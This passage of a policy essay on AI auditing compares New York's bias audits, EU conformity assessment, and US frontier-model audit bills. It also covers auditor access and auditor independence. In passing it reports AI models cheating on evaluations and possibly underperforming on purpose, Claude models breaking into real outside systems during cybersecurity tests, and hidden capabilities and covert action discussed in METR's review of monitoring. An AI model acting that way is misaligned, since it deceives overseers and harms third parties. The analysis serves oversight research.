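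The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources forced it to rely mainly on complaints. The first claim is weak evidence of compliance, because the department had hardly looked for violations. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to review posted audits better. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up ways to find violators without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

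WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts that the department will enforce the law more aggressively under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff. That would weaken the department's reason for waiting for complaints, but employers could still decide for themselves that the law doesn't cover them. Wright and colleagues would close this gap by covering any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Colorado's new law goes partway, covering tools that play more than a trivial part in the decision. Gerchick and colleagues would make employers file every audit with the enforcement agency in a standard format, for a public archive. Some employers had overwritten the previous year's audit with the new one.

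### The EU's technical standards

The EU AI Act has no equivalent of the 0.8 line. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risks, use suitable data, document the system, keep logs, give users instructions and make human oversight possible. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" degree. European standards bodies are supposed to turn these general duties into detailed technical documents called harmonised standards, but the standards are behind schedule. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, the authorities presume it meets the requirements the standard covers.

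Conformity assessment is the procedure by which someone checks all this before sale. For a hiring tool such as Pickwell's, that someone is the vendor. Pickwell would proceed as follows:

1. It sets up a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data handling and incident reporting.
2. It compiles technical documentation on the tool's purpose, design, training data, test results and known limits.
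3. It checks the documentation against each legal requirement, with the help of harmonised standards where they exist.
4. It checks that the way it actually built the tool, and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale, match the documentation.
5. It signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and enters the tool in an EU database.
6. It repeats the assessment if it later modifies the tool substantially.

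No outsider takes part, so this isn't an audit in the sense used here. A regulator can ask for the documents later, and Pickwell can be fined for a false declaration.

Outside checks are mandatory mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need such checks. Notified bodies, which are organisations designated by EU states, carry them out.

| Type of high-risk system | Who carries out the assessment |
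|---|---|
| Biometrics, if the provider follows harmonised standards in full | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometrics, if the standards are missing or the provider follows them only in part | A notified body |
| The other seven areas on the Annex III list, including hiring, credit and education | The provider |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Usually the notified body that checks the product under its own safety law |

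The notified body reviews the quality management system and the technical documentation. If it isn't satisfied with the evidence, it can demand further tests or run them itself. It then issues a certificate, valid for up to four years for a system on the Annex III list, and periodically checks that the provider still follows its procedures. If it refuses a certificate because of the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. When the police or immigration authorities are the intended users of a biometric system, a public authority does this work instead.

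Because the standards are late, a maker of facial recognition software loses the option of assessing itself and must find one of the few notified bodies able to do the work. Pickwell can still assess itself, but with less guidance. Suppose its own tests find an impact ratio of 0.70 for women. The Act requires Pickwell to look for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, take appropriate measures against it, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but no rule makes 0.70 a failure. New York has an outsider calculate the ratio but doesn't require anyone to decide whether it is good enough, while the EU requires that decision but leaves it to the company that wants to sell the tool.

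Vietnam goes further and requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems as well as conformity assessment, according to the law firm Cooley.

### The company's own promises

The American frontier measures have auditors check a developer against standards it wrote itself. Under section 10(d) of the engrossed Illinois bill, which matches Cooley's summary of the enacted law, a third party checks each year whether a large developer has complied with section 10. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a frontier AI framework covering ten subjects, such as how it sets danger thresholds and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied", describes and explains any material deviation, and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for the framework have real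 power.

An audit against a company's own published rules can reveal whether the company quietly ignores them when a release is late, since test logs and meeting minutes would show this. Two auditors who read the same logs should also reach much the same conclusion.

But the result depends on what the company promised. Aldous, one of the invented developers, promises in its framework to test whether each new model could help with biological weapons, "by methods we consider suitable", and to have senior managers consider the results before release. It gives its model one multiple-choice quiz. The model scores alarmingly well, and the managers discuss the result for twenty minutes and release the model. The auditor finds the quiz results and the minutes of the meeting, which show that Aldous did everything it promised, so Aldous passes.

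Lowmoor's framework commits it to a four-week laboratory trial, run by outside biologists, that compares novices who use the model with novices who don't. If the group using the model completes over 10% more of the steps, Lowmoor will not release the model. Lowmoor stops the trial after three weeks, when the difference is 4%, and releases the model. Its auditor will probably have to report a material deviation. Anyone who compared the two reports would conclude that Lowmoor was the more dangerous company, and Lowmoor's lawyers would advise it to promise less next year.

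The U.S. House of Representatives bill offers a partial remedy. Within 180 days of enactment, the Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks. If these required developers to name their tests and thresholds in advance, Aldous's sentence about suitable methods would no longer be enough. But under section 4(c), the auditor checks compliance with the developer's framework, and the section doesn't mention whether the framework meets the minimum. The government would have to identify any shortfall itself. The Illinois clause is slightly broader here, because the auditor checks compliance with the whole section, including the list of subjects a framework must cover. However, the framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, so a developer could meet that requirement by describing a poor approach.

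A developer can also change its rules. The Illinois General Assembly's text gives it 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and the reasons for it. The developer could apparently weaken a threshold, release a model the next day that would have failed the old one, and tell the public a few weeks later.

The Illinois text doesn't require auditors to verify that safety measures work, although Cooley tells its clients that AI audits will involve this. A demanding auditor might attempt it as part of assessing internal controls. If a framework says that filters will block dangerous requests, the auditor must establish that the company installed the filters. The company has to establish whether they stop a determined attacker only if its framework says it will do so.

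### Whether the precautions are good enough

Aldous would face that question directly in an adequacy assessment. Under section 5 of the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would have to retain a licensed IVO, which would judge the framework itself, the company's governance, its monitoring of risks and its response to the risks it finds. The assessment would also cover models that the company uses only internally. An IVO could reasonably report that one quiz is poor evidence about biological weapons, even though Aldous never promised more than that.

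The legal test is whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. The most natural reading is that the test compares expected values.

Suppose an IVO estimates that Aldous's new model will bring benefits of $20 billion over a year. The only catastrophe it considers is an engineered pandemic that would do $5 trillion of harm, including a money value for the lives lost. The IVO estimates a 10% chance that a capable group tries to use the model this way, a 30% chance that the group gets past the safeguards, and a 10% chance that the attempt then succeeds because of the model's help. Multiplying these gives a 0.3% chance of the pandemic, and 0.3% of $5 trillion is an expected harm of $15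 billion. The benefits are larger, so the mitigation is acceptable.

Now suppose a second IVO agrees about everything except the safeguards, which it thinks the group would get past half the time. The probability becomes 0.5% and the expected harm $25 billion, so the mitigation is unacceptable. The verdict changes at a probability of 0.4%.

| | First IVO | Second IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a group tries | 10% | 10% |
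| Chance that it gets past the safeguards | 30% | 50% |
| Chance that the attempt then succeeds | 10% | 10% |
| Probability of catastrophe in the year | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Expected harm | $15 billion | $25 billion |
| Expected benefits | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Verdict | Acceptable | Unacceptable |

Experience can't settle which IVO is right. Being 95% confident that the yearly probability is below 0.4% would take about 750 years of using comparable models without a catastrophe. Tests can narrow the estimate for the safeguards, because experts can try to break them and count how often they succeed. Tests help much less in estimating how many groups will try, or whether an attempt would succeed outside the laboratory. Those figures would come from expert judgement, and experts could easily differ by a factor of ten, while in this example a factor of less than two would reverse the verdict.

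The definition also doesn't specify whether to count benefits that other models provide. If a rival's model already provides nine-tenths of the same benefits, Aldous's model adds only $2 billion, and counting only that amount lowers the acceptable probability to one in 2,500. The wording suggests that the IVO should count the full $20 billion, but it doesn't rule out the smaller figure. The bill also sets no dollar value for a death.

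Whatever the numbers are, the definition seems too lenient because a company that already passes doesn't have to take further precautions, even when they are well worth the cost. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would lower Aldous's probability of catastrophe from 0.3% to 0.2%, reducing expected harm by $5 billion. Aldous passes without it, and the bill has the IVO recommend only the corrective actions "necessary to achieve" an acceptable level. British workplace safety law requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, so an employer can't refuse a cheap precaution because its business is valuable. A similar clause would improve the bill and wouldn't require anyone to estimate a total probability.

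The comparison is also lopsided because it counts all of a model's benefits but only its catastrophic risks. Large-scale fraud or discrimination would not count against a model unless it met the bill's definition of a catastrophe.

### Who sets the standard

IVOs will probably base their judgement on evidence that is easier to work with, such as how long skilled attackers need to defeat a safeguard, rather than writing down a sum like the one above. The bill would let them choose this evidence. An organisation applying for a licence must propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and a plan for keeping them up to date.

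One objection is that Congress would be letting the assessor set the standard. A private body would decide, through its choice of tests and assumptions, how much risk of mass death the public should accept in return for better software, which is a political question. One licensed IVO could find a developer lawfully safe while another found it unsafe, and the developer would prefer to hire the more lenient one. The developer would also struggle to know in advance what the law required.

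Defenders of this design can reply that a fixed standard would soon be outdated, because models change within months while legislation takes years. A test that is hard for this year's models may be trivial for next year's, and developers would have a strong incentive to train for any test fixed in law. The bill is meant to keep methods current by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete. The Under Secretary would also have to approve each IVO's plan before licensing it and set minimum requirements for all assessments, which would limit the assessor's discretion.

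That reply is strong on tests. New York's median rule shows how a fixed formula can miss what matters, even for a fairly simple tool. But New York also left the choice of test data open for flexibility, and some auditors used random numbers. Discretion works only if someone competent checks how assessors use it, and here the government would have the same difficulty as the IVO. A year without a catastrophe is 99.7% likely if the first IVO is right about Aldous and 99.5% likely if the second is, so a good safety record would barely help the government tell a careful assessor from a careless one.

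It would help to separate the choice of tests from the choice of how much risk to accept. Assessors could keep choosing the tests, which need frequent revision. The Under Secretary could use the power over minimum requirements to set some shared assumptions, such as what value to put on a life, whether to count benefits that rival models already provide, and how cautious to be when experts disagree. These assumptions need revision much less often than a test of laboratory skills, and an elected government has a better claim to decide them than a contractor hired by the developer. Two IVOs could still disagree about the evidence, such as whether attackers would get past Aldous's safeguards 30% or 50% of the time, but they would work from the same assumptions.

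## What the auditor is allowed to see

Assessors can test the safeguards of Aldous, the invented chatbot company, by attacking them, but how much they learn depends on what Aldous lets them use. They can type attacks into the public chatbot and count the successes. If Aldous gives them access to the model's internal numbers, they can have a computer search for attacks that no person would think of. They can also find out whether Aldous's own testers already knew of a weakness if they are allowed to read its files.

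The debate over access goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), in which Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that auditors learn too little by sending a model queries and reading its replies. Few outsiders could do anything else at the time. The paper called for access to the model's internals and to information about how the developer built, tested and deployed it. Anthropic and OpenAI have since given some outsiders more access, and much of the argument is now about terms, such as whether auditors may take notes and what they may publish.

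### What each kind of access can test

Aldous might make many different safety claims, and no single kind of access is enough to test them all.

| What the auditor gets | A claim it helps to test | A claim it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | The chatbot refuses a certain dangerous request today | The model would be harmless without its filters |
| Deeper query access: filters off, no usage limits, the model's written reasoning on view | The model lacks the skills to help build a weapon | The model has no skills that it hides during tests |
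| Model internals: the weights, and the activity inside the model as it runs | A little extra training doesn't bring out hidden skills | Aldous kept dangerous material out of the training data |
| Training records: data, logs, computing accounts | The data left out certain material, and the run used the stated amount of computing | The model stays within its permissions when staff use it |
| Internal deployments: logs of the model at work inside Aldous | Aldous's monitoring catches a model that breaks the rules | Managers would act on a bad result |
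| Staff interviews | The safety team had time to finish its tests and felt free to object | The model is below a danger threshold |
| Governance documents | Senior managers saw the results before release | The results were right |

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had relatively deep query access when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of the model's written reasoning helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and caught many cases of cheating. Someone who saw only the final answers would have had much more trouble detecting either. METR also sent OpenAI a checklist of questions. The answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading, but it had to take them largely on trust.

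Queries are a poor way to find rare failures. If Aldous's model does something dangerous once in every 100,000 requests, an auditor who sends 10,000 requests has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The auditor would need to send about 300,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If customers send 100 million requests a day, the model fails about 1,000 times a day. If the failure depends on a particular phrase, random queries will almost never produce it. An auditor with access to the model's internals can calculate how small changes to a request would change the reply, and use this to search for the phrase. The search can still fail, but it is much more likely to find the phrase than random queries are.

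Access to a model's internals also helps auditors find hidden skills. Suppose a model scores 20% on a test of laboratory knowledge, then 70% after the auditor briefly trains it on a few dozen worked answers. It is very unlikely to have learned that much from so few examples, so the first score probably understated what it could do.

Training records are the only good way to check some claims that decide whether a law applies, such as a developer's statement that its largest training run stayed below the compute threshold. An auditor would need records of which chips ran and for how long.

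Logs of internal use can contain failures that the company has missed, and preparing those logs for an outsider can be enough to reveal them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its model Claude had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of the model at work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed one set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, an outside organization.

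Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further incidents as serious as the four. No team of human auditors could read that many transcripts, so an auditor would have to test the search instead, for example by planting known violations among the transcripts and counting how many it catches. Such testing matters more when a company uses its own model to look for that model's misbehaviour.

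### Four levels of assurance

A clean audit report is worth little if the reader can't tell how much the auditor took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor verifies | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of what the company says | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Baseline for frontier AI generally |
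| AAL-2 | Less of what the company says | Risks across the company, with more non-public information | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again | More fully, the company's systems, internal processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Nothing that could hide a significant deception | All of this, and that the company has not materially deceived the auditor | Not yet feasible |

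Level 1 is the best of current practice, so developers and auditors could adopt it now. The case for level 2 is that an audit of one system can miss the danger. Brundage and colleagues point out that risk comes from software, hardware and management together, and that a model can do harm even if its developer never releases it. Aldous's public chatbot might pass every test while a stronger, unreleased model writes code for Aldous's engineers under weak supervision.

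At level 4 the auditor has to rule out serious deception by the company, which is much harder than checking what the company shows. Aldous could hand over one model with complete and accurate records, and run another on machines it never mentioned. To rule this out, the auditor would have to account for what all of Aldous's chips were doing and confirm that the model on a given server is the one the auditor tested, preferably without learning Aldous's secrets. Brundage and colleagues judge that neither the technology nor the organisations are ready for levels 3 and 4, and want companies and governments to pay for research and trials. Some of Brundage's co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies and would probably gain work from the proposal.

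The scale describes an audit at one point in time, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding may mislead within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models. They recommend stating in each report the conditions under which its findings hold, and treating a finding as void once those conditions fail. This would be a useful addition to a yearly audit, since a developer that updates its model every month will make 11 or 12 updates before the next one.

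### What the law would let auditors see

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would give a compliance auditor timely access to "all materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information reasonably necessary for the audit. This seems to cover every row of the first table, but what is necessary depends on what the developer's framework promises. To check Aldous's vague promise about biological risks, the auditor needs only the quiz results and the minutes of the managers' meeting, so Aldous could plausibly refuse access to the model's weights. A vague framework therefore limits both what the auditor may see and what they can criticise.

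The developer could also forbid the auditor to take notes, make copies or remove anything from the building. Suppose Aldous's framework requires a safety test before each update, and Aldous released 300 updates in the year. The auditor has to match 300 test dates in one system with 300 release dates in another, which takes an afternoon with a spreadsheet but is close to impossible from memory. Aldous could protect its secrets nearly as well by letting the auditor keep notes on a computer that never leaves the premises.

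The bill gives IVOs, which would do the adequacy assessments, more protection against developers' restrictions than it gives compliance auditors. A developer could impose only "reasonable" security rules on an IVO, "narrowly tailored" to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would also have to describe in its report any material limit on its scope, access or information. A compliance auditor would have to describe its methods and the nature of the information it reviewed, but section 4 doesn't expressly require it to report what the developer withheld. If Aldous kept its auditor away from the test logs, the auditor could list the documents it read without mentioning the logs. Congress could fix this by copying the sentence in section 5 that requires IVOs to report such limits into section 4.

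An Illinois auditor would have to see the confidential summaries of internal-use risk that developers send the state. The federal FRONTIER Act would require similar summaries every three months, but its compliance auditor would check only the framework and might never read the summaries. Neither audit would require anyone to examine a model's internals unless the developer has made a promise that depends on them.

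### Assessors inside the companies

Some developers have already given outsiders more than these audits would require. From February 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and published the results as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

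Six METR employees now have workspace, company equipment and internal tools at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the evaluators see safety material too sensitive to publish, then publish reasoned conclusions about it. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require certain redactions but cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic also works with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish.

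OpenAI followed in mid-November with four embedded assessors, listed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026): METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Each has agreed the scope of its work with OpenAI. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A delay is milder than a veto but could have a similar effect, because a model may be out of date within months.

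One important weakness in the comparison with banks is that a bank supervisor has a legal right to be there, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. This seems correct, although withdrawing METR's access now would embarrass Anthropic, and METR could say publicly that it had happened. Gyges also doubts METR's independence and thinks its staff is too small for the job.

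### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A review METR did under earlier, more restrictive terms is some of the best evidence of what outsiders miss when they read only a public report. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, on misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a cybersecurity blog, notes that the previous report rated it "very low".

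Anthropic's argument has eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe and pervasive unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage from several kinds of misbehaviour.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments.

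Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. But they believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

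The reasons for the rating matter more than the agreement on it, because a model's limited capabilities protect the public only until the developer trains a more capable one. If the next model is much better at acting covertly, the rating will have to rest on the safeguards and the alignment training, which METR found much less convincing. Anthropic accepts part of this, and lists as one of the report's limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

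After reading the withheld examples, METR's reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have overrated one of the main safeguards, with no way of knowing it. Anthropic may well have had an honest reason to withhold the examples, but even honest redactions can make a company look safer than it is, because the details most dangerous to publish are often the ones that reveal a weakness.

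METR itself called the review relatively lightweight. The reviewers could look for gaps in Anthropic's argument, but they had little chance of discovering facts that Anthropic had left out of its document.

METR had far more access for two reports it published on 5 November about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But it thought those models could plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

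The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), begins by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to share its main conclusions about risk, to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

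That right is valuable because readers might otherwise mistake a heavily redacted report for a careless investigation, but it doesn't let other experts check the work. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the evidence that was hardest to interpret.

### California's proposal for evaluators inside the companies

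California may make this kind of access compulsory. On 7 December 2026 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would place state-assigned evaluators inside large frontier developers. According to her summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), these are companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, notes that the bill also lowers the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, the same as the EU's. The bill would therefore probably cover Lowmoor and Castell, the two invented developers that escape the Illinois audit.

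AB 1 would amend SB 53, the state's 2025 disclosure law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while government bodies verify what they claim. Bauer-Kahan argues that the law leaves too much to trust, since much of what the public knows about this year's loss-of-control incidents comes from companies that chose to report them. A state-assigned evaluator would answer Gyges's objection to METR, because the company couldn't withdraw the invitation.

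The bill is still far from becoming law. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that its legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. In 2025, legislators removed a much milder evaluation duty from SB 53. AB 1 starts with stronger support. Mowshowitz, who endorses it, reports that the speaker of the Assembly is a co-author and the state's Department of Justice is a co-sponsor. But if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in its present form, the Act's ban on new state auditing obligations would probably block the evaluators.

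### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to worry about outsiders. A thief who copied a model's weights would gain a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and could remove its safeguards. A rival that learned how the developer trained the model might save months of work. Giving more people access also gives spies more people to bribe or deceive.

Other industries manage similar risks. Financial auditors read listed companies' unpublished accounts, which anyone could use to trade at a profit, and companies pay penetration testers to find out how to break into their systems. Brundage and colleagues cite both in arguing that AI companies could share secrets under similar controls. The controls include confidentiality agreements, review on the company's premises by only part of the audit team, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and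 developers.

The comparison with financial auditors and penetration testers is good but not perfect. A company's unpublished accounts lose most of their value to a trader once the company publishes them, and a company can fix the weaknesses a penetration tester finds. A training method may stay valuable for a year or more, and its essential idea may fit in a sentence that an auditor can't help remembering, so banning notes does little to protect it. METR also works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which are direct competitors. Using separate teams would reduce the risk of a leak but require more of the few people able to do the work.

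The objection is weakest for model weights, the secret whose theft would do the most harm, because an auditor can test a model's internals on the developer's own computers without ever holding a copy of the weights. It is strongest for training methods, but most safety claims don't depend on them. To find out whether Aldous's monitoring works, an auditor needs the logs and a chance to test the monitors. Training records are needed to check a few claims, such as how much computing a run used or whether the developer trained the model on the questions in a safety test. For these, one or two auditors could read the records on site and report only the answer. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI system summarise material too sensitive to share. That may work for some records, but an auditor who wants to know whether a model deceives its developer shouldn't rely on a summary written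 by that model.

Anthropic and OpenAI both gave assessors deep access while competing fiercely, so it is also hard to argue that such access is impossible. But they did so voluntarily, and they already knew the assessors. A developer required to admit an auditor it did not know could fairly ask for tighter controls, such as background checks and penalties for leaks. It would have a much weaker case for withholding evidence, because METR changed its view of Anthropic's monitoring only after reading examples that the public never saw.

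## Who chooses, pays and licenses the auditor

Access to evidence does little good if the auditor is reluctant to report what it finds. Under the Illinois law, a company like Aldous, the invented chatbot developer, will choose its own auditor, negotiate the fee and decide each year whether to rehire it. An auditor that wants the next contract has a reason to be lenient. The Center for Democracy and Technology made this point to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises the president on technology policy. NTIA's *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem* quotes the Center's warning that AI companies may be reluctant to hire auditors who are truly independent and rigorous.

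### What an honest report costs the auditor

Suppose Aldous pays an audit firm $5 million a year, of which $2 million is profit, and the firm expects to keep Aldous as a client for five more years, earning another $10 million in profit. The firm then discovers that Aldous skipped safety tests it had promised to run. If reporting this honestly would raise the chance of losing the client by 60 percentage points, it would cost the firm an expected $6 million.

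The firm could leave the skipped tests out of its report. It estimates a 5% chance that someone will expose the false report, which would cost it $60 million in fines, lawsuits and lost clients. The expected cost is $3 million, so the false report is more profitable. In general, a false report is more profitable when *d* × *V* is greater than *p* × *C*, where *d* is the added chance of losing the client after an honest report, *V* is the value of the client's future business, *p* is the chance of exposure and *C* is the cost of exposure.

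| Situation | Expected cost of an honest report | Expected cost of a false report | More profitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $6 million | $3 million | False |
| Aldous also buys consulting from the firm, worth $4 million a year in profit | $18 million | $3 million | False |
| Only a catastrophe would expose the false report, and its chance is 0.5% | $6 million | $0.3 million | False |
| Repeat checks raise the chance of exposure to 20% | $6 million | $12 million | Honest |
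| Exposure also costs the firm its licence, for a total of $150 million | $6 million | $7.5 million | Honest |
| Someone other than Aldous picks next year's auditor | Nothing | $3 million | Honest |

A ban on results-based pay would change nothing here because Aldous already pays a flat fee. The auditor is under pressure because it hopes to be rehired. Reputation is also a weak safeguard if the auditor expects bad work to be discovered only after a disaster. With a 0.5% chance of disaster, exposure would have to cost the firm more than $1.2 billion to make honesty the more profitable choice, and few audit firms have that much to lose.

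The model assumes that the auditor knows it is lying. An auditor with $10 million at stake can also favor the client without deciding to, by giving it the benefit of the doubt each time. Penalties for fraud do little to prevent this bias because nobody can prove it, so it is better to remove the $10 million stake.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this question comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the pollution regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results of a two-year trial of a different system. The trial covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, an organization that funds evaluations of development programs. The researchers put 233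 plants under the new system and left the other 240 to choose and pay their auditors as before.

The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent agencies went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors received a bonus for accurate reporting.

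Under the old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For particulates (soot and dust in the air), auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the usual differences between plants. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants. The fall in emissions is the part of the result that matters most for AI policy, because it suggests that honest auditing can change what companies do as well as what regulators know.

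Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so the trial can't show which of them produced the result. In the model, random assignment and central payment eliminate the cost of honesty, and repeat checks raise the chance of exposure. Either change might have been enough, or the auditors might have needed both. For example, a legislature that adopted only central payment couldn't count on the same result.

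### From hundreds of factories to a few AI developers

A second team can check a pollution audit by measuring emissions from the same chimney again. Parts of a compliance audit can also be rechecked, because another auditor can read the same test logs a month later. An adequacy assessment is much harder to recheck. If two IVOs put the chance that attackers get past Aldous's safeguards at 30% and 50%, a third assessor's estimate of 40% doesn't show that either of them lied. Repeat checks could still catch an IVO that ignored a test result or never ran a test, but they would do little about an IVO that consistently gave Aldous the benefit of the doubt.

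Random assignment can reduce an auditor's incentive to please a developer even when there are few auditors. If three firms draw lots, each has a one-in-three chance of auditing Aldous next year, whatever it reported this year. But in such a small market, a developer can still reward an auditor by hiring its staff, buying other services from it or praising it to the two or three other companies. A lottery may also send cybersecurity experts to assess a biological risk. Gujarat could replace a dishonest auditor fairly easily, but a government with only three AI auditors might hesitate to disqualify one.

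One advantage of having few clients is that the government would have the resources to check every report. If five companies counted as very large developers under the FRONTIER Act, their IVOs would owe ten reports in a normal year. A second team could repeat part of the work behind each one.

The U.S. House bill already lets the Under Secretary for AI Security order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which could serve this purpose. But it doesn't require the Under Secretary to do so, and it doesn't say that a different IVO must do the work. Requiring a government-chosen IVO to repeat a random part of every assessment would come much closer to what Gujarat did. The bill has no equivalent provision for compliance audits.

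### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron, a Texas energy company, paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $52 million in 2000, of which $25 million was for auditing and $27 million for other work, mainly consulting. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts in separate companies Enron had set up. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen's staff had shredded documents about the audit, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, after the firm had closed.

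The Andersen case is difficult for anyone who relies on reputation to keep auditors honest. Andersen had worldwide revenue of more than $9 billion, yet it risked the whole firm for a client that brought in about 0.6% of that. This made no sense for the firm as a whole, but it made more sense for the partners in Houston, whose careers depended on Enron and who would not bear most of the losses if the firm collapsed. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's own accounting experts, objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. An AI auditor could have the same problem if it let the team that depends on a client overrule its technical experts.

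Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise the auditors of listed companies. The board registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects a sample of their work and can fine or ban them. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee. Audited companies still pay their auditors, but the act barred auditors from selling them most kinds of consulting, made independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, and required the lead partner to hand over the account after five years.

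In about 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the PCAOB found that the auditor had not collected enough evidence to support its opinion on some important point. The board picks riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and most of these deficiencies don't mean that the accounts were wrong. Even so, the rate is high after two decades of inspections. This suggests that inspectors can find poor work that clients and investors would never notice, but that inspection alone doesn't make auditors careful.

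### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. The German company TÜV Rheinland was its notified body, the kind of organization that will also certify some high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act. TÜV inspected PIP's quality management system for more than a decade and kept renewing the company's certificates. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming, hid the industrial silicone and showed them false records. The French regulator discovered the fraud when it inspected the factory in 2010. By then, several hundred thousand women around the world had PIP implants.

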